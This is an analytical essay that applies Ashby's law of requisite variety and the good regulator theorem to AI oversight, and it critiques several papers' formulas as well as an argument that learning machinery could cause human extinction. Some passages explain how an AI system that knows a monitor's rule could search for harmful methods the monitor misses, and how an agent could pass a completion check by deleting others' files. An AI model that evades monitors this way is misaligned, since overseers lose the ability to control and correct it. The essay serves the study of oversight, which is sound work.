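An overseer can also give only so many responses in a day. In an informal version of the argument, a team of people oversees an AI system that always tells them the truth, recognises every potential problem and asks them whenever it is unsure. The team could still lose control, because people can think only so fast. As the system grows, it may need answers to more and more different questions, and the team will fall behind unless its members can think faster, perhaps by enhancing their brains.

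More optimistically, the number of important decisions per day might stay about the same as the system grows. Or people might be able to tell the system once what they want, in a finite message, and then leave it to work unsupervised. That message might be quite short, or it might need about as much data as a simulation of a human brain.

Suppose the team can answer 500 questions a day. A system that makes 50,000 decisions a day can ask about one in every 100, but if it grows to five million a day, it can ask about only one in every 10,000. The team can keep up if most of the new decisions are of familiar kinds, since one rule about refunds can settle a million refund requests. But the team will fall behind if the system keeps moving into new kinds of work that need new rules. We can't tell from the law of requisite variety which will happen.

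### When the overseer cannot tell the cases apart

The table for sorted lists requires only two responses, but the overseer has to know which one to give. An overseer who can't tell correct lists from wrong ones can only release them all or withhold them all. As with the dial, having more responses would not make up for the missing information.

Sorted lists are unusual because checking one is much easier than producing it. Nobody has a similarly quick way to check that a large program has no security holes or that a patient's treatment plan is the best available. In such cases, methods may still fall into two groups, but telling which group a method belongs to may take as much skill as doing the task.

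An imperfect check can also miss the same thing every time. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut. Elderly passengers are less likely to appear in the data, so the company may cut routes they rely on. Collecting more data from the app would not solve this. Similarly, if an overseer checks only whether an AI agent finished its task, every method that finishes the task by deleting someone else's files will pass, however many tasks the overseer checks.

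### When the system moves second

In Ashby's game, the overseer sees the disturbance before choosing a response. In his table with three rows and three columns, this lets the overseer always get outcome *a*. If the overseer has to announce a column first and chooses α, the other player can get *b*, *a* or *c* by choosing row 1, 2 or 3. The overseer has as many responses as before but no longer has any control over the outcome. The same is true of the other columns, and of every table that meets the column condition.

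Chin and colleagues describe a security guard who passes one entrance every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes to break in unnoticed. They also mention the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built before the Second World War. The line would have worked where it stood, but Germany went through Belgium instead. An AI system is in the same position as the intruder and Germany if it knows how the overseer will respond and can choose its method accordingly.

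The guard could patrol at random times. In Ashby's table, an overseer who secretly picks each column with probability one third gets *a* one time in three, whichever row the other player chooses. That is better than announcing a column to an opponent who wants to prevent *a*, but much worse than getting *a* every time.

Some responses work even if the system knows about them. For example, if a system has no way to send messages outside a building, knowing this doesn't help it send them. But a system that knows about a rule such as "stop whatever the monitor flags" has a reason to look for harmful methods that the monitor doesn't flag.

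The variety of methods matters most when the system searches for one that the monitor misses. If a monitor misses one harmful method in 10,000 and the system picks among harmful methods at random, the monitor will catch nearly every one it uses. If the system searches instead, it needs to find only one that the monitor misses, and a system with more methods has more to try. The overseer's estimate of effective variety also becomes unreliable, because the rule itself changes which methods the system will use. These problems arise only if the system can search and has some reason to do so, but they don't require an infinite number of methods.

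### When harmless results are not enough

A stop button can prevent an AI doctor from prescribing the wrong drug, but curing the patient also requires choosing the right one. Suppose there are 1,000 diseases and each needs a different drug. If the target set requires every patient to be cured, whoever chooses the drugs needs 1,000 responses and has to know which disease each patient has. Each disturbance does need its own response here, but the disturbances are the diseases, not the AI system's methods of diagnosing them.

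Ashby made the same point about intelligence tests, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes. He treats the possible questions as disturbances and the possible answers as responses, so a person's score is limited by how much information they can carry from question to answer. An overseer who can't choose among 1,000 drugs has to let the AI system choose, and can then only accept or reject its choice.

This is the situation in Yampolskiy's version of the argument, where the AI system needs enough variety to deal with the world. He is right that a system without that variety will fail some patients, but that doesn't mean people cannot limit what the system does. If the pharmacy also stocks 200 poisons that cure nothing, a ban on prescribing them makes the patients safer without depriving anyone of a cure. Similarly, if a system has infinitely many possible outputs, we can forbid infinitely many of them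 and still leave an acceptable response to every disturbance.

Yampolskiy's conclusion would follow if every restriction strong enough to make the system safe also removed a response it sometimes needed. Some restrictions do have this effect. Chin and colleagues say that rules meant to keep a system in line with someone else's goals typically reduce its effective variety, though they add that the system sometimes needs more variety to serve those goals. The law of requisite variety cannot show in general whether safety requires removing a needed response, because that depends on which responses are dangerous and which are needed.

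The hard cases are those in which the same response helps in some situations and does harm in others. Warfarin, for example, prevents dangerous blood clots in some patients but can cause fatal bleeding in others. Banning it would leave some patients without a drug they need, but if it is allowed, someone has to check which patients can take it safely.

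## Formal claims about AI oversight built on the law

Some papers base formulas for AI systems on the law of requisite variety rather than only citing it. The four below circulate as preprints, and none lists a reviewing journal or conference on its first page, so it is unclear whether anyone independent has checked their mathematics.

### An inequality that every overseer satisfies

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose rules for companies that run many AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human help. They use control theory for the single agent, complex systems theory for groups of agents, cybernetics for the people who supervise them, and the engineering of reliable software services for the whole fleet. Ashby's law comes in at the supervision layer, where they write that oversight must satisfy

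H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

Here H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. The paper gives no proof. It also claims that the agents' variety grows combinatorially while a person's stays fixed, and concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

The formula can't support this conclusion, because it holds for every overseer. Its right-hand side is the mutual information I(A;O), which also equals H(O) − H(O|A). Since H(O|A) can't be negative, the right-hand side can't exceed H(O).

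For example, suppose the agents have 1,024 equally likely behaviours, or 10 bits.

| Overseer | H(O), in bits | Right-hand side, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Is asleep, so everything goes ahead | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin to decide whether to block | 1 | 0 |
| Blocks the worst half of the behaviours | 1 | 1 |
| Responds to each behaviour differently | 10 | 10 |

All four overseers satisfy the inequality, including the one who is asleep.

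Ashby's entropy bound would have ruled some of them out. With the agents' behaviour as the disturbance and the overseer's action as the response, it becomes H(E) ≥ H(A) − I(A;O), where E is the outcome. If the company can tolerate at most h bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the overseer needs

I(A;O) ≥ H(A) − h

If h is 2 bits, the overseer's responses must carry at least 8 bits of information about the agents, and only the last overseer in the table qualifies. The printed formula replaces h, which the company chooses in advance, with H(A|O), the uncertainty the overseer actually leaves. A worse overseer leaves more uncertainty, so the formula requires less information from it.

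Even the corrected inequality needs the column condition. Without it, buffering lowers the requirement. When the third overseer blocks any of 512 behaviours, the outcome is the same, that nothing happens. This lowers the requirement by at least log₂ 512 = 9 bits, from 8 to below zero, so the corrected inequality doesn't show that a person with a stop button must fail.

Telukunta and colleagues also give an inequality that an overseer can fail:

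V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the gain from tools such as automatic triage, summaries and AI assistants. The proposal calls for companies to calculate both sides when the agents' variety is highest, and to block deployment if the left side is too small. However, it doesn't specify whether V is a number of possibilities or a number of bits, and the required gain depends heavily on which is meant. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions and its supervisor has 20 responses. Ten independent agents have 20¹⁰ joint behaviours, or about 10 trillion. If V counts possibilities, G has to be about 500 billion. If V is in bits, ten agents have ten times the variety of one, and G has to be only 10.

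The warning about growth is more persuasive. A company that automates agent deployment can add agents faster than it adds oversight, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. The extra oversight needed depends on how many of those interactions require a separate decision.

Their evidence doesn't settle that. They coded 62 documented incidents, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments by which of the four layers each involved. Fifty-one of the incidents involved more than one layer, which is a reason to look beyond the single agent. But they did not measure the entropy of any agent's behaviour or the gain of any oversight tool. They had expected a substantial share of incidents to belong mainly to the group or supervision layers, but only 9 did. This is partly because their coding rule assigned each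 incident to the first layer that could have stopped it.

### A gate that has to keep up

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, argue that making a system more capable doesn't make it more controllable. The two main variables in their model are capability, S, which runs from 0 to 1, and permission, c, which is the probability that a *gate* takes effect when needed. A gate is a check that allows or denies what the system does. The system can deliver only c × S in use, so if c is zero, it delivers nothing however capable it is.

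A *bifurcation* is a point where a small change in conditions changes the states in which a system can settle. One of their equations for capability, S, is S = 1 − e^(−ΓS), where Γ measures how strongly capability feeds its own growth. If Γ is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. If Γ is 2, there is also a solution at about 0.80, and the system settles there. They prove, without using Ashby's law, that the bifurcation happens at Γ = 1 for every growth curve that starts at zero and keeps flattening.

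The law comes in with the gate, which they describe by three properties:

- *Resolving power* is how many kinds of disturbance the gate can tell apart, measured in bits.
- *Independence* is whether the gate can act against the interests of the system it guards.
- *Delay* is how long the gate takes to act.

Li and Lu cite Ashby for the requirement that resolving power be at least as great as the system's behavioural diversity. They set that diversity at log₂(1 + MS) bits, where M is the size of the range of tasks. They assume that a company adds resolving power through investment and loses a fixed fraction of it through staff turnover, drifting standards and new models. If resolving power falls below the system's diversity, the gate starts to fail and the company loses a larger fraction of its resolving power.

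Suppose the system fully covers 1,023 tasks, so its diversity is 10 bits. The gate loses 10 per cent of its resolving power a year, or 20 per cent once it has fallen below 10 bits, and investment adds 1.2 bits a year. A gate that starts above 10 bits settles at 12, where the 10 per cent loss equals the 1.2 bits added. A gate that starts below 10 bits settles at 6, where the 20 per cent loss equals the 1.2 bits added. Keeping a working gate above 10 bits takes more than 1 bit of investment a year, but raising a failed one back above 10 bits takes more than 2. A short lapse in funding can therefore do lasting damage, because once the gate has fallen below 10 bits, returning to the old level of funding won't restore it.

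This behaviour, which physicists call hysteresis, follows from the equations, but the equations are assumptions. Ashby's theorem doesn't imply that a failing gate decays faster, or that it loses a fixed fraction each year. Independence and delay don't appear in the equation for resolving power. Li and Lu treat independence as a precondition, and cite the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose safety interlock failed after its makers moved it into the machine's own software.

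Their formula for diversity is also an assumption, and one of their main conclusions depends on it, namely that the maximum cost of the gate grows with the range of tasks and not with capability. Since S can't exceed 1, diversity can't exceed log₂(1 + M). In the example, raising S from 0.5 to 1 adds only one bit. But the formula counts the tasks a system covers, not the methods it has for each one, so it leaves out the unlimited variety that was supposed to make oversight hard.

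They acknowledge that the conclusion no longer holds unconditionally if diversity follows some other formula. They also report that measured audit costs grow as a power of scope, not as its logarithm. By their formula, going from about a thousand tasks to about a million doubles the maximum cost, whereas growth with the square root of the number of tasks would multiply it by about 32.

The appeal to Ashby is weak too. A gate that can only allow or deny has two responses, so it can remove at most one bit of variety under the column condition. With a diversity of 10 bits, at least 9 bits would remain however well the gate told the behaviours apart. Such a gate can work only if many behaviours call for the same response, as with the sorted lists, and then it doesn't need to tell them all apart. (They set aside weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model helps to train a stronger one, as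 "teaching" rather than "guarding".)

For human gates, Li and Lu cite two trials of journal peer review in which a single review detected between 21 and 30 per cent of problems. At those rates, it would take 8 to 13 independent reviews to miss only 5 per cent. They also examined 240 accepted changes to four large open-source programs and found an average of about 1.3 reviewers per change. The comparison assumes that programmers miss as much as journal reviewers do, and that different reviewers miss different things. Adding reviewers won't help if they all miss the same problems. The figures also don't show whether a failed gate is harder to restore than to maintain. Li and Lu say that nobody has yet verified any of their claims on a real system.

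### Core and periphery

Engineers usually divide a system into parts, test each part and its connections, and infer that the whole will work. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, doubt that this is enough for AI. An AI system changes its surroundings, which alters its later inputs, so it is hard to say where the system ends. Cody and colleagues propose dividing the system by what stays the same over time.

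They begin with Ashby's law, which they write as

minimum V(outcomes) = V(disturbances) − V(responses), or zero if that is negative

This equation omits the theorem's column condition and gives an exact value where the theorem gives only a lower bound. The window shutter leaves less variety than the equation predicts, and the twenty unconnected buttons leave more.

The *core* of a system between two times is the set of inputs and outputs that are the same at both, and the *periphery* is the rest. For example, suppose an AI agent can read and write files on Monday, and by Friday it can also send email. Reading and writing files belong to the core, and sending email belongs to the periphery. However, the formula for the periphery includes only what is new at the later time, so it would miss any ability the agent lost during the week.

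Cody and colleagues infer from the law and these definitions that if a system successfully regulates its environment, and the environment's core has more variety than the system's core, then the system's periphery must make up some of the difference. With 5 bits in the environment's core and 3 in the system's, the periphery would have to supply 2. This holds only if every difference in the environment needs its own response.

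The definitions may still be useful to an overseer. Under them, a neural network's core is the rules for passing information between layers, and its periphery is the weights and training data. Engineers can specify and test the core in the ordinary way, but they can't do this for the periphery, where most of the difficulty of overseeing a trained system lies.

In a follow-up, *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025) claim that making a system more intelligent must at some point depend mainly on its periphery. They reason that the variety of the surroundings can grow indefinitely, and that a system's "bounded" variety can't keep up. But by "bounded" they mean unchanging, and an unchanging system can still have unlimited variety. For example, a fixed program for addition can give endlessly many different answers.

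They also took an image-recognition network that had learned to sort pictures into 10 classes and trained it further on a dataset with 100 classes, tracking an entropy for each layer in its final part. At least three layers hardly changed, and the middle layers changed most. They use this to illustrate core and periphery. The entropy describes how evenly a layer's weights spread their effect across different directions, not how many things the network can do. Doubling every weight in a layer would leave its entropy unchanged.

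The same authors call a system "core-dominant" if its core has at least as much entropy as its periphery, H(C) ≥ H(P). From this they derive H(P) ≤ H(C|P), which does not follow. If the core and the periphery are both copies of the same fair coin toss, each has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the periphery reveals the core, so H(C|P) is zero. They then require H(C) to be no more than a threshold δ, and say this ensures that the core has enough variety. It doesn't, because a core with no variety would also meet the requirement.

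### The argument that no control loop can cover everything

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up Landry's reasoning, make a much stronger claim. They argue that nobody can keep self-sufficient learning machinery safe in the long run. By this they mean machinery that learns and can make its own replacement parts without people, which would involve running mines and chip factories. "Safe" means that the risk of human extinction stays below some acceptable level over decades or centuries. The argument has five steps:

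1. Every method of control is a loop that senses what is happening, predicts the effects, compares them with what is wanted and corrects them.
2. The loop has finitely many sensors, computers and ways of acting, so it can cover only a small part of the machinery's physical effects.
3. Some effects help the parts that caused them to last or multiply, so those parts become more common, even if nobody intended this.
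4. This selection works through all the effects, including those the loop misses, so the loop can't stop it.
5. Machines need different conditions from people, such as the temperatures above 1,400°C used in making chips. Selection gradually changes the planet to suit the machines, and people die out.

Ellen cites several results for the second step. They include Ashby's law, which he cites on the grounds that the world may have more variety than any model inside the machinery could match. He leaves out the formal reasoning to keep his account short.

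One critic agreed that the machines' physical needs would create a pressure, but argued that intelligent beings can resist such pressures for generations. Parents teach children to use a toilet, for example, and most Hindus in India have long refrained from eating cows. Ellen replied that children depend on adults and evolved to learn from them, while self-sufficient machines would not depend on people. He added that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, that cows and people need similar surroundings, and that nearly every machine would have to show restraint. The critic answered that AI designers are trying to build in what evolution gave children. That seems a fair answer to a claim of logical impossibility, though it doesn't show that the designers will succeed.

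Another commenter suggested that a single AI with good values and control over the whole planet would notice the danger and change course, or shut itself down if nothing else worked. Ellen objected that this assumes the AI can control its own effects, which is the point in dispute.

The first critic also suggested using many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. If three safeguards each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail that year is one in a billion. Ellen replied that this works for aircraft because engineers know what they have to protect and conditions are fairly stable. Learning machinery keeps changing in ways that the designers of its safeguards didn't foresee. One such change could defeat all three safeguards together, and the one-in-a-billion figure would no longer apply.

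Finally, the critic said it would be easy to describe toy worlds in which control succeeds, and asked what makes control impossible in our world for every possible mind. Ellen answered that selection works through far more effects than control can reach. He said anyone who disagrees would need to show that the selection is simple enough for the machinery to model. A reader of the exchange still thought Ellen had asserted this more than proved it.

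The reader seems right that a loop covering few effects may still cover the ones that matter. A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without tracking its molecules. A loop that corrects one effect in a million succeeds if those are the only dangerous ones, and a loop that misses one in a million fails if that one is lethal. Ellen himself says the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control, and the five steps don't measure either.

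Landry and Ellen also make a weaker claim, that nobody can guarantee a low enough risk. Ellen considers this sufficient reason not to build such machinery. The weaker claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require extinction to be inevitable. But it still covers every possible safeguard, so the lack of a guarantee today doesn't establish it.

### Theorems, new labels and analogies

None of these works proves a theorem about AI in particular. The entropy inequality in the CASE framework holds for any two random quantities, even if neither involves AI or oversight. Li and Lu prove results about their equations, but these would apply to AI only if someone showed that AI systems and their overseers obey those equations.

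The corrected CASE inequality is Ashby's theorem with "agents" and "overseer" in place of "disturbance" and "response". Cody and colleagues start from an equation that is the same theorem with new labels and a missing condition, and they add definitions of core and periphery.

The remaining claims are analogies. Under one rule, human variety times gain must match the agents' variety. Under another, a gate's resolving power must cover a system's diversity. Both rules use the idea of matching variety, with no demonstration that each behaviour needs its own response. Landry and Ellen combine the same idea with an analogy to natural selection.

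## Whether an overseer must contain a model of the system

The law of requisite variety limits what an overseer can achieve with a given amount of information, but it doesn't specify what the overseer must contain. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, tried to prove that regulating a system requires building a model of it, which most people had considered only one of several options. People now call their result the good regulator theorem.

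If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", anyone overseeing a highly capable AI system would need a model of it, and a faithful model of a system with unbounded methods might have to be as complicated as the system. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, read the theorem in roughly this way. They describe good regulation as a one-to-one match between the regulator's states and the system's, and they count it as a fault if the regulator has far more or far fewer states than the system.

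### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns the state of the system (S), the regulator's response (R) and the outcome (Z). S affects R, and both directly affect Z. In Conant and Ashby's airport example, S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, R is what happens in the control tower, and Z is the result, good or bad. Each state has a fixed probability, the regulator sees the state exactly, and a fixed table gives the outcome for each pair of state and response. The theorem holds for any such table, so it doesn't need the column condition.

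Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). They considered other measures, such as whether the outcome stays in a set of good outcomes, but preferred entropy partly because it still works when people can classify outcomes but not measure them, like the species of fish in a trawler's net.

The proof starts with a regulator that makes H(Z) as small as possible. Suppose that in some state it sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome *a* and sometimes one that leads to outcome *b*. Over all states, one of these outcomes, say *a*, is at least as likely as the other. If the regulator always chooses *a* in that state, *a* becomes more likely and *b* becomes less likely by the same amount, which makes the two probabilities more unequal. This always lowers the entropy, so the original regulator can't have minimized H(Z).

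A best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator might pick among them at random, but using one fixed response for each state would not affect Z. The response then depends only on the state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

Conant and Ashby call this the simplest kind of best regulator, and call it a model because its responses are the system's states "seen through" h. They accept that a regulator with leftover randomness can be just as successful, but dismiss it as "unnecessarily complex". Such a regulator isn't a model in their sense, so the word "every" in the title is too strong even on their own definitions.

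### Four states, added and multiplied

Suppose S is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, R can be any of the same four numbers, and Z = S + R modulo 4, so that 4 counts as 0, 5 as 1 and so on. A regulator that always gives the same response leaves all four outcomes equally likely, with an entropy of 2 bits. This one leaves no entropy:

| State S | Response R | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
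| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

If the regulator instead tossed a coin in state 3 to choose between responses 1 and 2, the outcome would be 0 seven times in eight and 1 the rest of the time, so the entropy of the outcome would be 0.54 bits. By the argument in the proof, the regulator should always give the response that leads to the more common outcome, 0.

It seems fair to call this regulator a model of the system, because anyone who sees its response can work out the state. They can do so only because addition gives a table that meets the column condition.

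Now suppose the numbers are multiplied, so that Z = S × R modulo 4. If the regulator always gives 0, the outcome is always 0 and its entropy is zero. The theorem still holds, since a constant is a function of the state, but the mutual information between state and response is also zero. As with the closed shutter, someone watching the regulator would learn nothing about the system.

The theorem doesn't even give a reason to prefer the constant regulator to the alternatives. A regulator that gives 2 in state 2 and 0 in every other state also always produces the outcome 0, because 2 × 2 is 4. It involves no randomness, so it is just as simple by Conant and Ashby's standard.

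### "Model" and "good" in a weak sense

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a piece of mathematics. Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from some information about it. Conant and Ashby's regulator has nothing to reconstruct, because in their proof it receives the system's state directly. A regulator that only copies its input to its output counts as a model of whatever it is connected to.

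The word "good" is also weak, because low entropy doesn't mean anybody wanted the outcome, as with the water bath stuck at 80°C. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) repeats Daniel Scholten's similar example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C).

An ordinary thermostat doesn't fit the diagram well either, because it is error-controlled, meaning that it responds only after the temperature has drifted. Conant and Ashby regarded error control as primitive and concentrated on regulators that sense the cause of the error, although they said that much of their argument covers both kinds. A cow regulates its temperature in both ways. A centre in its brain triggers heating when its blood cools, and nerves in its skin trigger heating when ice-cold air blows past, before the blood has cooled.

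Conant and Ashby still concluded that a designer could now start by building a model without worrying that the work would be useless, and that there could no longer be any question that the brain models its environment. The constant regulator shows that neither conclusion follows.

### Tasks that arrive later

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He replaces low entropy with expected utility, which scores outcomes by how much someone wants them, so the bath stuck at 80°C no longer counts as a success. He also has the regulator see only some data X, not the state. The best response then depends only on the probabilities of the states given X. If two sets of data lead to the same probabilities, the same response is best for both.

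This regulator still only behaves *as if* it worked out the probabilities first. To show that it really has to store them, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator sees X and keeps some record of it, M. Later it receives a second piece of data, Y, which determines the task, and it has to choose its response from M and Y alone. He shows that M must be equivalent to the probabilities of the states given X if four conditions hold:

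- The regulator's decisions are the best possible.
- The information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to keep some of it.
- Keeping information is costly, so M contains no more than it needs.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that whenever two sets of data give different probabilities, the best response differs in at least one task.

If two sets of data give the same probabilities, the same responses are best in every task, so a record that distinguished them would waste space. When the probabilities differ, some task needs different responses, and a record that didn't distinguish the two sets would sometimes lead to the wrong response.

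The addition example shows how the tasks determine what the regulator has to store. Suppose it observes S on Monday and has to respond on Tuesday, when S is no longer visible. If the task is always to make Z even, it needs to store only one bit, whether S was odd or even. If the task is always to make Z either 0 or 1, one bit is again enough, for instance whether S was in the lower half (0 or 1) or the upper half (2 or 3). But if either task might come up on Tuesday, the regulator has to store S exactly, which takes two bits, because every pair of states needs different responses in at least one of the tasks.

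The need to save memory also matters. Without it, a regulator could keep a raw recording of everything it saw on Monday and work nothing out until Tuesday. It would regulate just as well, but few people would call the recording a model.

Harwood's post states exactly what the 1970 proof shows, without changing the theorem. If a regulator achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy and has no unnecessary randomness, the state determines its response. He thinks this is a neat result about random variables and entropy, but that we learn little about models from it. He suggests that responding as a function of the state is at most a property that a regulator with a real model would also have.

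Wentworth was unsure whether his version of the theorem for imperfect information would still hold if the regulator's aim were low entropy. A regulator that maximizes utility can choose the best response to each set of data separately, but one that minimizes entropy can't, because the best outcome to aim for in one case is whichever outcome it produces most often in the others. Harwood later proved a version for imperfect information and low entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025).

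### What a thermostat "believes"

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, ask when an outside observer can consistently interpret a regulator as having beliefs. The regulator's internal state determines its action, which changes the environment. The environment then returns a signal that updates the internal state. The setup also includes a "good set" of acceptable combinations of regulator and environment.

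A regulator succeeds if some group of these combinations of regulator and environment states lies entirely inside the good set and the system never leaves that group once it is in it. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can say that the regulator "believes" the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that group. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change as a reasonable person's would, given the regulator's actions and the signals it receives, except that the regulator may forget things. They also prove the converse, that a regulator succeeds if an observer can attribute to it beliefs that change in this way and according to which the goal is always met.

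For example, suppose a thermostat has two internal states, "heating" and "idle". The room warms by one degree each minute in the heating state and cools by one degree each minute in the idle state. The thermostat switches to heating if the room reaches 19°C and to idle if it reaches 21°C. If the thermostat starts in the heating state at 19°C, the temperature goes from 19°C to 20°C to 21°C and back forever, and never leaves the good range of 19°C to 21°C.

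| Internal state | Temperatures that occur with it | "Belief" |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 19°C, 20°C | The room is at 19°C or 20°C |
| Idle | 20°C, 21°C | The room is at 20°C or 21°C |

Suppose the thermostat is heating and "believes" the room is at 19°C or 20°C. A minute later, the room must be at 20°C or 21°C. If the signal shows that it has reached 21°C, the thermostat switches to idle, and its new belief includes both 20°C and 21°C. This is vaguer than necessary, because the signal has ruled out 20°C, but the belief always includes the actual temperature.

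Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the regulator, what its goal is and which group of combinations to use. A different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Their theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so only one belief, which never changes. They call this model trivial and compare it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

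For this reason they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always start with a model. However complicated the environment in their theorem is, a doorstop remains a simple object. All the complexity is in the observer's description of the environment.

### A model of the disturbance only

Control engineers have a more exact result, the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. In its classical form, it applies to linear systems in which the controller must remove an error completely, even if the system's properties differ slightly from what the designer expected. Such a controller must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbances.

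A controller's model of a disturbance can be very small. Suppose a room loses heat at a constant but unknown rate, and the heater's output is proportional to how far the room is below its target. The room will always settle a little too cold, because the heater would be off at the target temperature. If the controller also keeps a running total of past errors and adds heat in proportion to it, the total grows until the heater exactly makes up for the loss. That single number is the controller's model of a constant disturbance. For a disturbance that rises and falls at a fixed frequency, the controller must contain an oscillator with the same frequency.

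Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that a simple on-off thermostat keeps no running total of its error, so the temperature swings around its target and never settles. The thermostat therefore fails by the standard of the internal model principle, though it succeeds if any temperature from 19°C to 21°C is acceptable.

### A version in terms of program length

Ruffini also offers his own theorem, which uses no probabilities for the system's states. It relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

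In his version, a regulator is good if the record of what happens is simpler with the regulator switched on than with it switched off. The difference between the two complexities is Δ. The regulator contains a model of the world if a description of the two together is shorter than two separate descriptions, and the number of bits saved is M. Before seeing any record, Ruffini gives a program of length L a weight of 2 to the power −L, so that shorter explanations count as more likely. He then shows that, once the record is known, the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator is at most

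C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If Δ is 30 bits and M is 10, the limit is about a millionth of C, and every further bit missing from M halves it. Ruffini concludes that a regulator with a large Δ very probably shares a lot of information with the world.

The closed shutter shows the flaw in this conclusion. A detailed record of the weather it keeps out might take a million bits to describe, while the shutter might take a hundred. M can't be much more than a hundred, because two things can't share more information than the simpler one contains. Δ is therefore nearly a million, and the formula makes this combination extremely improbable, even though it is what happened. It is improbable only if we have seen just the quiet room and so expect the weather to be simple too. Once we know that the weather is complicated, a simple shutter explains the quiet room as well as an elaborate regulator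 that shares a lot of information with the weather.

Ruffini also claims that all the combinations with a small M are improbable when taken together. That doesn't follow from a limit on each one's probability, because there may be enormously many of them. He suggests estimating Δ with ordinary file compression, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

### What an agent's choices reveal

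In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result closer to the one Conant and Ashby announced in their title. They are as critical of the original theorem as Wentworth is, and say that a regulator being deterministic is no real evidence that it has a model.

The agent under study can pursue many different goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

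"General Agents Contain World Models" shows that anyone who can give a competent agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the environment's probabilities. In a simplified example, we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We tell the agent to pull the lever 100 times and let it choose between two goals, having the door open at most 30 times or having it open more than 30 times. The agent will usually choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. We then repeat the choice with other numbers to find where the agent switches goals, which shows roughly how likely the door is to open on each pull.

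If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and at most about 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. So an agent that is good at longer tasks must contain a more accurate model.

For rare events, the error can exceed the probability itself. If P is one in 1,000 and the goals have 101 steps, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times P. An agent can therefore meet this standard of competence and still treat a one-in-1,000 accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to get the right result with its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it chooses optimally.

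In a test of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Real environments are far larger, and an agent can rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

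These results apply more naturally to a capable AI system than to its overseer. A system needs to know a lot about its environment to carry out many long tasks, but an overseer can decide whether to release a sorted list without that knowledge. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract the system's model of the world and use it to check whether the system's plans are safe, which would be most useful where the system understands its environment better than people do.

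However, the extracted model describes the environment, not the system's methods. Two agents that always make the same choices yield the same model, even if they use completely different procedures. The overseer would also inherit any errors the agent makes about rare accidents, and those accidents may be what the overseer most needs to know about.

### How much the model has to contain

When an overseer does need a model, the model can leave out any difference that doesn't affect whether the outcome is acceptable. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls "world model" an ambiguous term and similarly notes that such a model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

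Suppose a system's state S can be any whole number, the regulator responds with a number R, and the outcome Z = S + R is acceptable if it is even. The system has infinitely many states, but the regulator needs only to distinguish odd S from even S and to respond with 0 or 1. Similarly, an overseer who approves an AI system's action if it passes 20 yes-or-no checks needs at most 20 bits of information about each action, however many methods the system might have used to choose it.

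By Wentworth's argument, the model has to grow as the overseer takes on more varied tasks. An overseer responsible for everything a system might affect would need to keep far more than 20 bits. But the size of the model depends on how many differences matter to those tasks. So neither the good regulator theorem nor its later versions show that an overseer must be as complex as the system it oversees.

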